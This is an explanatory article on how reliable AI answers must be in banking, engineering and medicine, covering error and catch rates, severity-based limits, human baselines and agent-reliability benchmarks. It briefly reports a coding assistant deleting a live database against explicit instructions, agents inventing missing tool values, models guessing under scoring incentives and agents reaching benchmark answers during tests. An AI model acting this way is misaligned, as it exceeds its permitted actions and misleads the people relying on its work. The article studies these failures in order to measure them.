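# How reliable AI answers must be in banking, engineering and medicine, and how to establish it

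## What makes an AI answer reliable enough to act on

Reliability is how consistently a system does its stated job under stated conditions. Engineers apply the idea to machines, and it now has to apply to AI systems that answer questions. A rough sense that the answers are "usually good" is enough for many uses, but not where a wrong answer costs money, damages a structure or harms a patient. In those cases, somebody has to decide beforehand how many wrong answers are acceptable, and then find out how many the system gives.

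Suppose a bank uses an AI system to read 200,000 figures a year from loan documents (interest rates, repayment dates and the debt limits borrowers have agreed to). The system gets 1% of the figures wrong, and the bank's reviewers catch 60% of those errors. An engineering firm uses an AI assistant to check structural load calculations, which test whether a beam can carry the weight a design puts on it. A hospital uses another to answer nurses' and doctors' questions about drug doses. All three examples are invented, including the bank's numbers.

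### Why a fluent answer can be wrong, and can change

Each of these systems has a language model at its core, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, selecting each one based on the probabilities it calculates for every token in its vocabulary. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that the model therefore produces plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts. Grammar and tone recur throughout the training text, so the model nearly always gets them right, but a particular fact may appear there once or never. Polished writing is therefore poor evidence that an answer is true.

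Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) derive a minimum error rate for language models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three of the four were at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, when they first published the work in 2025. They show mathematically that, for facts that follow no pattern, the error rate of a model that has completed only its first training stage should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts seen once serve as a proxy for facts the model has never seen. The result covers an idealised setting, and later training removes many of these errors. Some remain, partly because most tests give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so developers who tune a model to score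 well also tune it to guess.

Giving the bank's system documents that contain the figures, so that it need not recall them, helps but does not guarantee correct answers. The preprint of the same work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials when asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, even though the word was in the question. Models process tokens, not letters, so they are poorly suited to counting letters.

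The preprint also gives an example of an answer that changes. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

The most obvious cause of such variation is sampling. A system often picks the next token at random, weighted by probability, instead of always taking the most likely one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace how one different token can lead to a different search query or tool call, and eventually to a different refund decision. Setting the "temperature" to zero turns off this randomness but does not fully remove the variation. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digit, and a server may add in a different order when it handles several requests together than when it handles one alone. According to *How Much Determinism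 Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), that last digit can decide between two tokens that are almost tied. Hydari and Iqbal also list live databases, retrieved documents, timeouts and changes of model version as sources of variation, none of which a fixed random seed can control.

If a system answers a question about a dose correctly once in a trial before the hospital buys it, that is weak evidence that it will answer the same question correctly next time. Consistent answers aren't strong evidence of accuracy either, since a system can repeat the same mistake every time.

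### Counting the errors that get through

The *error rate* is the share of a system's answers that are wrong, for a stated task and a stated definition of wrong. For example, a bank must decide before counting errors whether a correct interest rate attached to the wrong loan is a wrong answer. The rate is calculated only from answers given, so it excludes questions the system declines.

A *checker* is whoever or whatever judges whether an answer is right: a person, a program or another AI model. The *catch rate* is the share of the system's errors that a check finds before anyone acts on them. An *undetected error* is a wrong answer that passes every check and that somebody then acts on. With $N$ answers a year, error rate $e$ and catch rate $c$, and assuming that the bank acts on every figure that passes, the number of undetected errors is

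$$N \cdot e \cdot (1-c) = 200{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.4 = 800.$$

The system makes 2,000 errors a year and the reviewers find 1,200, so the bank acts on 800 wrong figures, or one in every 250 read. Halving the error rate would reduce this to 400, as would raising the catch rate from 60% to 80%. This assumes the two rates are independent, but reviewers who rarely see an error may well get worse at spotting one, so halving the error rate could help less than this calculation suggests.

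It also treats all 800 errors as equal. *Severity* is how much harm an error does if nobody stops it, and it varies widely within a single task. A wrong digit in a filing reference wastes a few minutes, but a wrong digit in a debt limit can hide a borrower's breach. Severity varies even more across tasks. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. For the load-checking assistant, the direction of the error also matters, because passing an overloaded beam is far worse than flagging a sound one.

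People often estimate risk by multiplying the probability of a failure by its average severity. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give this formula for safety violations but warn that in AI systems that take actions, most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. An average describes neither kind well. A catch rate averaged over all errors has the same weakness, because a checker could find 60% of errors and still miss most of those that matter.

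### Two undetected errors

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. The report cited books and papers that do not exist and contained an invented quotation attributed to a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, told the Associated Press (2025) that he had found up to 20 errors. The first he noticed was a book attributed to a colleague, and he knew at once that something was wrong because he had never heard of it.

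Many people could have caught these errors earlier. A catalogue search would have shown that the books were missing, and anyone who checked the judgment would have seen that the quotation was not in it. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department also had the report, and the letters in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025) begin with a journalist's enquiry in August, after publication. According to the same letters, Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and confirmed that these tools had likely contributed to the errors.

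The department asked for the final instalment back, which was A$97,587.11 of a contract worth about A$440,000. Its spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that the refund was over A$97,000. Both sides maintained that the findings and recommendations stood. Even if they do, Rudge's point about the quotation is hard to dismiss: the report was in effect an audit of legal compliance, and it misstated the law to the government that relied on it.

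In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It told Moffatt to book a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days of its issue, even after travelling. This was wrong, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew at full fare and applied for the reduction, but did not receive it.

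Air Canada could have caught the error by comparing the chatbot's text with its own policy page. It argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule there. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

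The tribunal did not find that a language model made the mistake, although people often cite the case that way and Pan and colleagues include it among AI failures. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a note by the law firm McMillan, observes that the decision leaves unclear whether AI was involved at all. The tribunal thought the technology made no difference to who was responsible for a wrong answer.

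A refund or a modest award settled both disputes, but a wrong dose or an overloaded beam may cause harm that a refund cannot repair.

### Right answer, wrong use

*Verification* checks whether the system produced an answer correctly. *Validation* checks whether the system is right for the way it is used. An answer can pass verification but fail validation, and more checks for copying or arithmetic errors would not find the problem. For example, the bank's system may correctly copy an interest rate from a loan agreement that a later amendment has replaced. The dose assistant may correctly quote the adult dose when the patient is a child. The load assistant may confirm every multiplication in a calculation based on the wrong building code.

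*Reliability & Trustworthiness*, a discussion paper from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), makes much the same distinction without using the two words. It defines reliability as consistently meeting well-defined requirements, and adds that trust also depends on those requirements being correct and useful in the user's context. The Deloitte affair went wrong on both counts. Nobody verified the citations, and the department had assessed and agreed to specific AI tools for analysing computer code, which is a different task from completing references in a report meant to provide assurance of legal compliance.

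It is less settled how far verification should examine the system's reasoning. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. There is a good case for this, since a load check that is right only because two mistakes cancelled out cannot be relied on next time. But as they acknowledge, the reasoning a model prints may be made up after it has reached the answer, so reasoning that looks sound does not show that the answer is reliable. They also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person.

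### The three parts of a reliability claim

The claim "this system is 99% reliable" means very little on its own. Pan and colleagues, who come to AI from industrial reliability statistics, argue that such a claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the *operating conditions* (the users, inputs, tools and settings for which the claim holds) and evidence gathered under those conditions. Testers need the definition to count failures, and users need the operating conditions to judge whether the results apply to their own documents. A new model, prompt, tool or document collection can invalidate the evidence, so the system's owner has to retest whatever the change affects.

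Their worked example comes from self-driving cars, where good records exist. Companies that test on California's public roads report the miles they drive and each "disengagement", or exit from autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo recorded 224 disengagements and Zoox 58. But Waymo drove far more miles, so it had 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles against 0.593 for Zoox, about a seventh of Zoox's rate. The definition of failure also limits what these rates can show. A disengagement is not a crash, and the count leaves out dangerous driving when nobody takes over.

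SimpleQA, a typical benchmark, is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. People often quote a model's accuracy on it (the share of questions it answers correctly), although its creators did not intend that as the headline figure. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on this test. But o4-mini answers almost every question, and more than three quarters of its answers are wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. Choosing by accuracy would therefore give the hospital the more dangerous system.

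The same researchers tried a simple safeguard on several models. The model answers twice, and the system withholds the answer if the two disagree. For GPT-5 this cut accuracy, the headline number, from 49% to 42%. But their scores imply that it also cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, which lowered the error rate among the answers given from roughly 47% to 25%.

The accuracy figure lacks a usable definition of failure, because it counts a wrong answer and an honest refusal the same way and ignores severity. The test conditions also don't resemble those in a bank or hospital, since the questions are trivia and involve no loan file, no patient and no colleague waiting to act. The figure is evidence of how one configuration did on those questions. It does not show how often the system would get the same dose question right ten times running, or how many of its errors a pharmacist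 would catch. Pan and colleagues describe benchmark averages as measures of capability, and a Princeton study of AI agents likewise separates capability from reliability.

The bank's 1% is no more usable until somebody specifies what it means. They would need to define a figure as wrong if it differs from the agreement currently in force or belongs to another loan, and to name the document types, languages and model version. They would also need to record who compared how many figures with which *answer key*, the set of reference answers, which may itself contain mistakes. An assurance case sets out such a claim as a written argument that other people can challenge.

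## Setting the error rate a task can bear

Whether 800 undetected errors a year are too many depends on how much harm they do. The bank should set its limit before it looks at any particular system, or it may be tempted to accept whatever error rate its favoured product already achieves. An overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, describes the same order for industrial safety systems. Engineers specify the risk they can tolerate, work out how dependable the protection must be, and only then build it. Tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context, based on their society's values, so engineers cannot find it by measuring the system.

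### Working back from the harm

The bank starts by listing the errors that could do harm. These might include a wrong digit, a figure attached to the wrong loan, a rate that a later amendment has replaced, and a report that an agreement has no debt limit when it has one. The people who use the figures should help write the list, because an error that no one has thought of will not be counted. The IEC overview cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery, which found that the primary cause was the specification in 44% of incidents and design and implementation in only 15%.

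Next, the bank grades the severity of these errors by how much each would cost and whether anyone could undo it. Three or four grades are usually enough.

The bank then counts how many answers a year could contain an error of each grade. If usage may grow, it should use the higher number, because doubling the number of answers halves the error rate it can allow.

The next figure to set is the catch rate for the errors that matter. Industrial safety has a close equivalent called diagnostic coverage. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* defines it as the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostic tests detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. Detecting harmless failures therefore does not raise the figure. If the bank can only guess its catch rate, it should guess low, because people who review mostly correct output can miss many errors.

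Finally, the bank fixes the number of undetected errors it will tolerate in a year, $T$. Setting the earlier formula for undetected errors, $N \cdot e \cdot (1-c)$, equal to $T$ gives the highest error rate the bank can allow:

$$e_{\max} = \frac{T}{N(1-c)}.$$

If the bank tolerates 100 undetected errors a year, the system's error rate can be at most 100 / (200,000 × 0.4) = 0.125%, or one wrong figure in 800. At that rate, the system would make 250 errors a year, and reviewers would catch 150 of them. Its actual error rate of 1% is eight times that limit.

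The bank could also close the gap with better review, either by keeping the 1% error rate and raising the catch rate to 95%, or by combining a 0.5% error rate with a 90% catch rate. It should also check what happens if its estimates are off. If reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the allowed error rate falls to about 0.083%, and with no review it is 0.05%. Review at a 60% catch rate raises the allowed error rate to only two and a half times what it would be with no review.

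The expected loss is the number of undetected errors multiplied by their average cost. If the average cost were €3,150, an invented figure, 800 errors would cost about €2.5 million a year and 100 would cost about €315,000. The bank can compare the difference with the price of a second check.

### What the average hides

That €3,150 average could come from very different mixtures of errors. Suppose that, of the system's 2,000 errors a year, 1,600 are minor, 380 are moderate and 20 are severe. Reviewers catch 65% of the minor errors and 40% of the rest, so they still catch 60% overall. The supplier then offers an update that halves the minor errors but doubles the severe ones. All the figures in this table are invented.

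| Grade of error | Cost of each | Undetected now | Expected loss now | Undetected after update | Expected loss after update |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minor (filing reference) | €10 | 560 | €5,600 | 280 | €2,800 |
| Moderate (repayment date) | €500 | 228 | €114,000 | 228 | €114,000 |
| Severe (debt limit) | €200,000 | 12 | €2,400,000 | 24 | €4,800,000 |
| All | | 800 | €2,519,600 | 532 | €4,916,800 |

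The update nearly doubles the expected loss, even though the error rate drops from 1% to 0.61% and undetected errors fall by a third. This happens because almost all of the loss comes from a few wrong debt limits.

So the bank needs a separate limit for each grade. Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 figures are debt limits, and the bank will accept one undetected error among them every ten years. With a 40% catch rate, the formula gives a maximum error rate of 0.1 / (10,000 × 0.6), or one in 60,000. The system currently gets one debt limit in 500 wrong, which is 120 times too many. With a blanket limit of 0.125%, the bank would have missed this. If errors fell evenly across all the figures, a system that met the blanket limit would still leave seven or eight wrong debt limits undetected each year.

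### Limits in aviation and industrial safety

Aviation has tied allowed failure rates to severity since the 1960s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, sets out the current scheme in guidance for aircraft manufacturers. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) grades each "failure condition", a particular failure considered together with its effects on the aircraft and the people aboard:

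- A major condition significantly reduces safety margins. Its average probability should be about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, or lower.
- A hazardous condition may kill or seriously injure a few people. The limit is about 1 in 10 million per flight hour.
- A catastrophic condition kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit is about 1 in a billion per flight hour.

British regulators derived aviation's well-known target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours from rough assumptions in their work on Concorde. They took the probability of a severe accident to be about one in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of such accidents, which gave one in 10 million hours for all systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, so one in a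 billion is the limit for each condition rather than for the whole aircraft. The FAA says that its values are not accident-rate goals and that it has kept them because safety in service has been acceptable.

The method used to set the number applies to AI better than the number itself. Somebody decides how much total harm is tolerable, assigns the system a share of that harm, and divides the share among the ways the system can fail.

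Aviation rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A calculated probability below one in a billion is insufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Under the guidance, where one further fault would be catastrophic, the probability that a protection has already failed unnoticed should be at most 1 in 1,000. By comparison, the bank's reviewers, as a backup, miss four errors in ten.

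Factories, refineries and railways use IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns. It defines four safety integrity levels, and the required level depends on how much a safety function must reduce the risk. In the IEC's example, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. A safety function that reduces this risk by a factor of 80 stretches the interval to about 800 years, which puts it in level 1. Rausand gives these bands for the four levels, and Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* has matching figures:

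| Level | Probability of failure each time it is needed (low demand) | Probability of dangerous failure per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

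The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains that the low-demand column is for protection that has to act no more than about once a year. In *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, the control-equipment maker Omron handles that case by dividing the tolerable rate of hazardous events by the rate of demands. This is the bank's formula in different notation.

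A supplier might claim "level 4 reliability" for an AI system because it fails only once in 10,000 to 100,000 answers. Over 200,000 answers a year, that would mean 2 to 20 failures, whereas a continuously running function at level 4 should go more than 10,000 years between dangerous failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarises level 4 as a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000, without specifying whether that is per use or per hour. That figure is stricter than the level 4 range for failures per use and at least a thousand times looser than the range for failures per hour.

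These bands also don't include a method for showing that a language model meets them. Many of a model's errors resemble what Rausand calls systematic failures, which have a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design or procedures. Data on how often valves wear out help little with such errors. The draft third edition of the standard's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), adds a clarification on AI to its scope, and voting on it is due to close on 13 November 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration grades risk in a similar way with its risk matrix, as do structural engineers with their targets for the probability of collapse.

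### How often people get it wrong

One test of an error limit is whether the people who now do the work would meet it. The best evidence comes from clinical research, where staff copy large amounts of data and auditors count the mistakes. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, collected 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and pooled their results after removing outliers. People who read medical records and picked out the values a study needed got 6.57% of them wrong. A single person typing values from a form into a database got 0.29% wrong. When two people typed the same values independently, the rate was 0.14%.

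Whether the bank system's 1% error rate is good by these figures depends on the task. Finding the current interest rate in a long agreement with several amendments is much like reading a medical record, where people's error rate would be more than six times the system's. Copying a rate from a standard form is more like typing, and the system would make more than three times as many errors as people do. Both comparisons assume that bank staff make errors about as often as research staff did a few decades ago.

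Average human error rates also hide large differences between teams. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports on four research sites that entered data twice and compared the two versions. Before correction, the error rate was 0.015% of values at one site and 2.12% at another, about 140 times higher. At the site with the higher rate, 44% of participants had at least one error in their data. A bank's error rate could rise similarly if it counted loans with at least one wrong figure instead of counting individual wrong figures.

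The definition of an error can matter just as much. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a study in which people working alone to extract data from journal articles had an error rate of about 30%, regardless of experience. That study counted even small discrepancies from the reference answer as errors.

Human errors also vary in severity. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* reports that manual review of lung-function records produced six errors in 1,100 values, or about 0.5%. One was a wrong height, but two were wrong medical record numbers, which could link a result to the wrong patient.

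These studies all concern data work, so they provide no baseline error rate for diagnosis or dosing in a hospital, or for load calculations in an engineering firm. Hospitals and engineering firms would have to measure their own staff's error rates, using the same definition of an error that they apply to the AI system.

### Better than people, or below a fixed limit

Suppose the bank measures its staff and finds that the system makes fewer errors. One view is that this is enough to accept the system, since the realistic alternative is the staff. If the bank's clerks made errors as often as the record readers in the pooled studies, rejecting a system with a 1% error rate would mean keeping a process with a 6.57% error rate. Fixed limits can also be rather arbitrary, as the Concorde arithmetic shows.

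Even then, the bank should compare undetected errors. If clerks get 2% of figures wrong, but reviewers know the usual slips and catch 85% of the errors, 600 a year go undetected. The system leaves 800 undetected, even though its error rate is half the clerks'.

The argument for a fixed limit starts from the scale at which one system can repeat an error. Twenty clerks will tend to misread different agreements in different ways, but a system that misreads a standard clause may do so in every loan that contains it. Over ten years, 100 scattered errors a year give the same average as 1,000 errors in one year and none in the other nine. The bank could probably absorb the scattered errors, but a thousand wrong debt limits at once might threaten it. Rabanser and colleagues describe a New York City government chatbot that gave ten journalists different answers to the same question, all of them wrong,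 whereas ten officials answering separately would be less likely to all be wrong.

A repeated error is easier to spot, and one correction may remove it everywhere. This is a fair point in favour of the human comparison, but these advantages only help once somebody has noticed the error.

AI also makes errors that people don't expect. Reviewers know that tired clerks swap digits, so they check for that. In July 2025 a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes, and few review procedures guard against that kind of error. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a system that fails on an identifiable group of tasks can have the same accuracy score as one that fails unpredictably. People can take over the identifiable tasks, but they have no such remedy for unpredictable failures. *An AI Odyssey, Part 1* makes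 a similar contrast between AI models and the Pentium chip of the 1990s, which got some divisions wrong without warning. Engineers could define precisely how the chip failed, but an AI model's errors are much harder to bound.

Comparison with human workers seems reasonable for minor errors that are scattered and easy to reverse. A fixed limit is easier to justify for severe errors, because an average over past human work is a poor guide to a rare cluster of failures. The bank could require the system to leave no more undetected minor errors than its clerks do, and separately to get no more than one debt limit in 60,000 wrong. The clerks may well fail the second test too, in which case the bank already has a problem that rejecting the system would not solve.

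## How error rates change as AI systems become more capable

The bank's system gets 1% of its figures wrong, and the bank can tolerate at most 0.125%. AI models improve quickly, so the bank could wait for a better one. Waiting will help only if errors on the bank's own task fall about as fast as general test scores rise, and if the bank doesn't use the better model to take on much more work.

### Accuracy and reliability in the Princeton study

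Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group mentioned earlier, tried to measure whether the two trends move together. They released a preprint in February 2026 and published a revised version at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. The revised version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, counting GPT-5.2 twice because they ran it at two settings. The oldest models date from early 2024, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

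The agents attempted two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or cancel bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26.

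Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its finished work, and had another model, GPT-4o, check for broken rules. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups. Each metric is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The ranges below come from the leaderboard on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

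| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action mix | Whether the agent uses the same types of action each time | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | Whether it takes them in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay similar | 0.68–0.81 |
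| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | How much survives a change in data formats or tool interfaces | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | How much survives a rewording of the instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
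| | Brier score | How close stated confidence comes to the actual outcome, task by task | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen | 0.39–0.88 |

If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that succeeds in all five of five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes out of five give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04.

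The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. The overall score is different from accuracy: the agent with the highest score on the leaderboard, 0.87, was right 74.6% of the time.

The least accurate agent on the leaderboard completed 16.7% of tasks and the most accurate completed 80.0%, but overall reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.85 between them. Consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.77 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.97, so most of the increase in reliability comes from predictability. Accuracy has also risen steeply over time, while reliability has improved only slightly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

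Some specific results matter more to a bank or hospital than the average. Agents handled broken tools well but could still go wrong when a request was reworded, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different search. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a task. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

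### Objections to the metrics

The numbers have already changed once. The preprint's formula for outcome consistency mistakenly gave a task zero unless all five attempts agreed, an error that several readers spotted. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's post on the preprint, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, compared with 55% to 87% on the corrected leaderboard. The group also found that agents could get GAIA's answers during the test, from a file that contained them or from copies of the benchmark online, and blocked both.

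The general finding held after these changes, but some of the details changed. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported from the preprint that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark, GAIA, and one-seventh as fast on customer service. The revised version reverses that order, with reliability improving moderately on customer service and barely at all on GAIA. Claims that cite one-seventh as a general rule of AI progress therefore rely on a figure from before the corrections.

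The predictability score also depends partly on accuracy, because it uses the Brier score, although the researchers designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy. An agent that claimed 90% confidence in everything it did would score 0.32 if its accuracy were 16.7% and 0.83 if it were 80%, but in both cases its confidence would give no clue about which answers to trust. The real scores for the least and most accurate agents are 0.43 and 0.81, while their discrimination scores are 0.57 and 0.54. Much of the apparent gain in reliability may therefore be accuracy counted again.

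The tests are also narrow. Each of the 26 customer-service tasks accounts for almost four percentage points of the score, and the safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement. Each benchmark also used only one *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results. The choice of scaffold can matter a lot. According to the same university's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, with a newer scaffold, especially after the Princeton team corrected some grading errors. The team then declared the benchmark solved. Pan and colleagues also warn that the ranking of agents varies with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

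A more basic objection is that reliability will follow once accuracy is high enough, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but estimate that high-stakes work without human review would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. The bank's maximum error rate for debt limits, one in 60,000, falls within that range, and neither benchmark comes close to testing it.

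### Why models guess

Better models still give wrong answers when they could decline, partly because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise a model's score but not lower it. Kalai and colleagues criticise this scoring rule.

They propose a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer, zero for declining and deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. For a model with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

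$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ set at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model gains by answering only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right. The hospital could score its dose assistant this way. Whether the penalty would change a model's behaviour depends on the developer using it in training, and on the model having some usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong.

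That signal is weak in many agents. The most accurate agent on Princeton University's leaderboard has a discrimination score of 0.54, which means that, given one task it completed and one it failed, it is more confident on the completed task only 54% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues also tested discarding the answers with the lowest confidence. On GAIA this modestly improved accuracy for most models. On τ-bench it was mostly no better than discarding answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit.

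Calibration, by contrast, has improved noticeably in recent models, but a model can be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers. If the bank's system were right on 99% of figures and reported 99% confidence in every one, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help reviewers find the errors. Systems that withhold doubtful answers also need discrimination. In the GPT-5 trial described earlier, answers were withheld when two attempts disagreed, yet about a quarter of the remaining answers were still wrong.

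Agents also guess when they act. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. One of these papers tested requests that lacked information a tool needed, and found that the models tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking for it. At the bank, an agent making this error would make up a debt limit for an agreement that has none.

### How errors compound over a long task

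If each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$, and one failed step ruins the result, the chance of completing all $n$ steps is $p^n$. An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. To complete 99% of hundred-step tasks, it would have to fail at no more than about one step in 10,000.

The bank might use the system's figures to write a summary of each loan. If each summary contained 20 figures and 1% of figures were wrong, about 18% of summaries would contain at least one wrong figure, assuming errors occur independently.

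Chains of separate systems follow the same arithmetic. Kahn describes a study that linked an image-analysis tool with 90% accuracy, a transcription tool with 85% and a diagnostic tool with 97%, and reported 74% for the three together, which is the product of the three numbers. Kahn infers that one in four patients might get a wrong diagnosis, but this does not follow from the multiplication. The diagnostic tool may reach the right conclusion despite a transcription error, and all three tools may fail on the same difficult patients, which would leave more of the others with correct results. The formula is useful as a warning, but a hospital would have to test the whole chain to find its error rate.

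Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the same idea to time in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model an agent has a constant chance of failure for every minute that the task would take a skilled person. Success then decays like a radioactive substance. If $h$ is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

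$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

If an agent is equally likely to fail at every minute of a task, and it completes tasks of length $h$ half the time, then the longest task it can complete with probability $q$ is $h \cdot \ln q / \ln 0.5$. This is $0.32h$ for 80% success and $0.0145h$ for 99%. An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

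Ord's model can be checked against figures from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR reports a system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the system completes at a stated success rate. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. From that, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes, so the model is far too optimistic here.

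A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent reliably fails some short tasks and easily handles some long ones, its success rate drops early and then declines slowly. A constant failure rate per minute can't produce that shape. METR fits a more gradual logistic curve to its results. Extending that curve through the same two points would give a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, while Ord's model gives about four minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, because confirming such a low failure rate takes many more trials. The gap between them shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance on work that has to be right 99% of the time.

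Newer measurements don't settle the matter. In January 2026 METR re-measured Opus 4.5 with a revised set of tasks and put its 50% horizon at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only "at least 16 hours" because its tasks do not support reliable estimates beyond that. Even under Ord's model, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would mean a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. METR's tasks also come mainly from software and research, so these horizons don't carry over directly to loan documents or drug doses.

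Longer tasks may change the kind of errors as well as the number. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, working with Anthropic, separated errors that recur the same way on every attempt from errors that vary at random. The random share grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones. The random share could grow even if a model made fewer errors overall.

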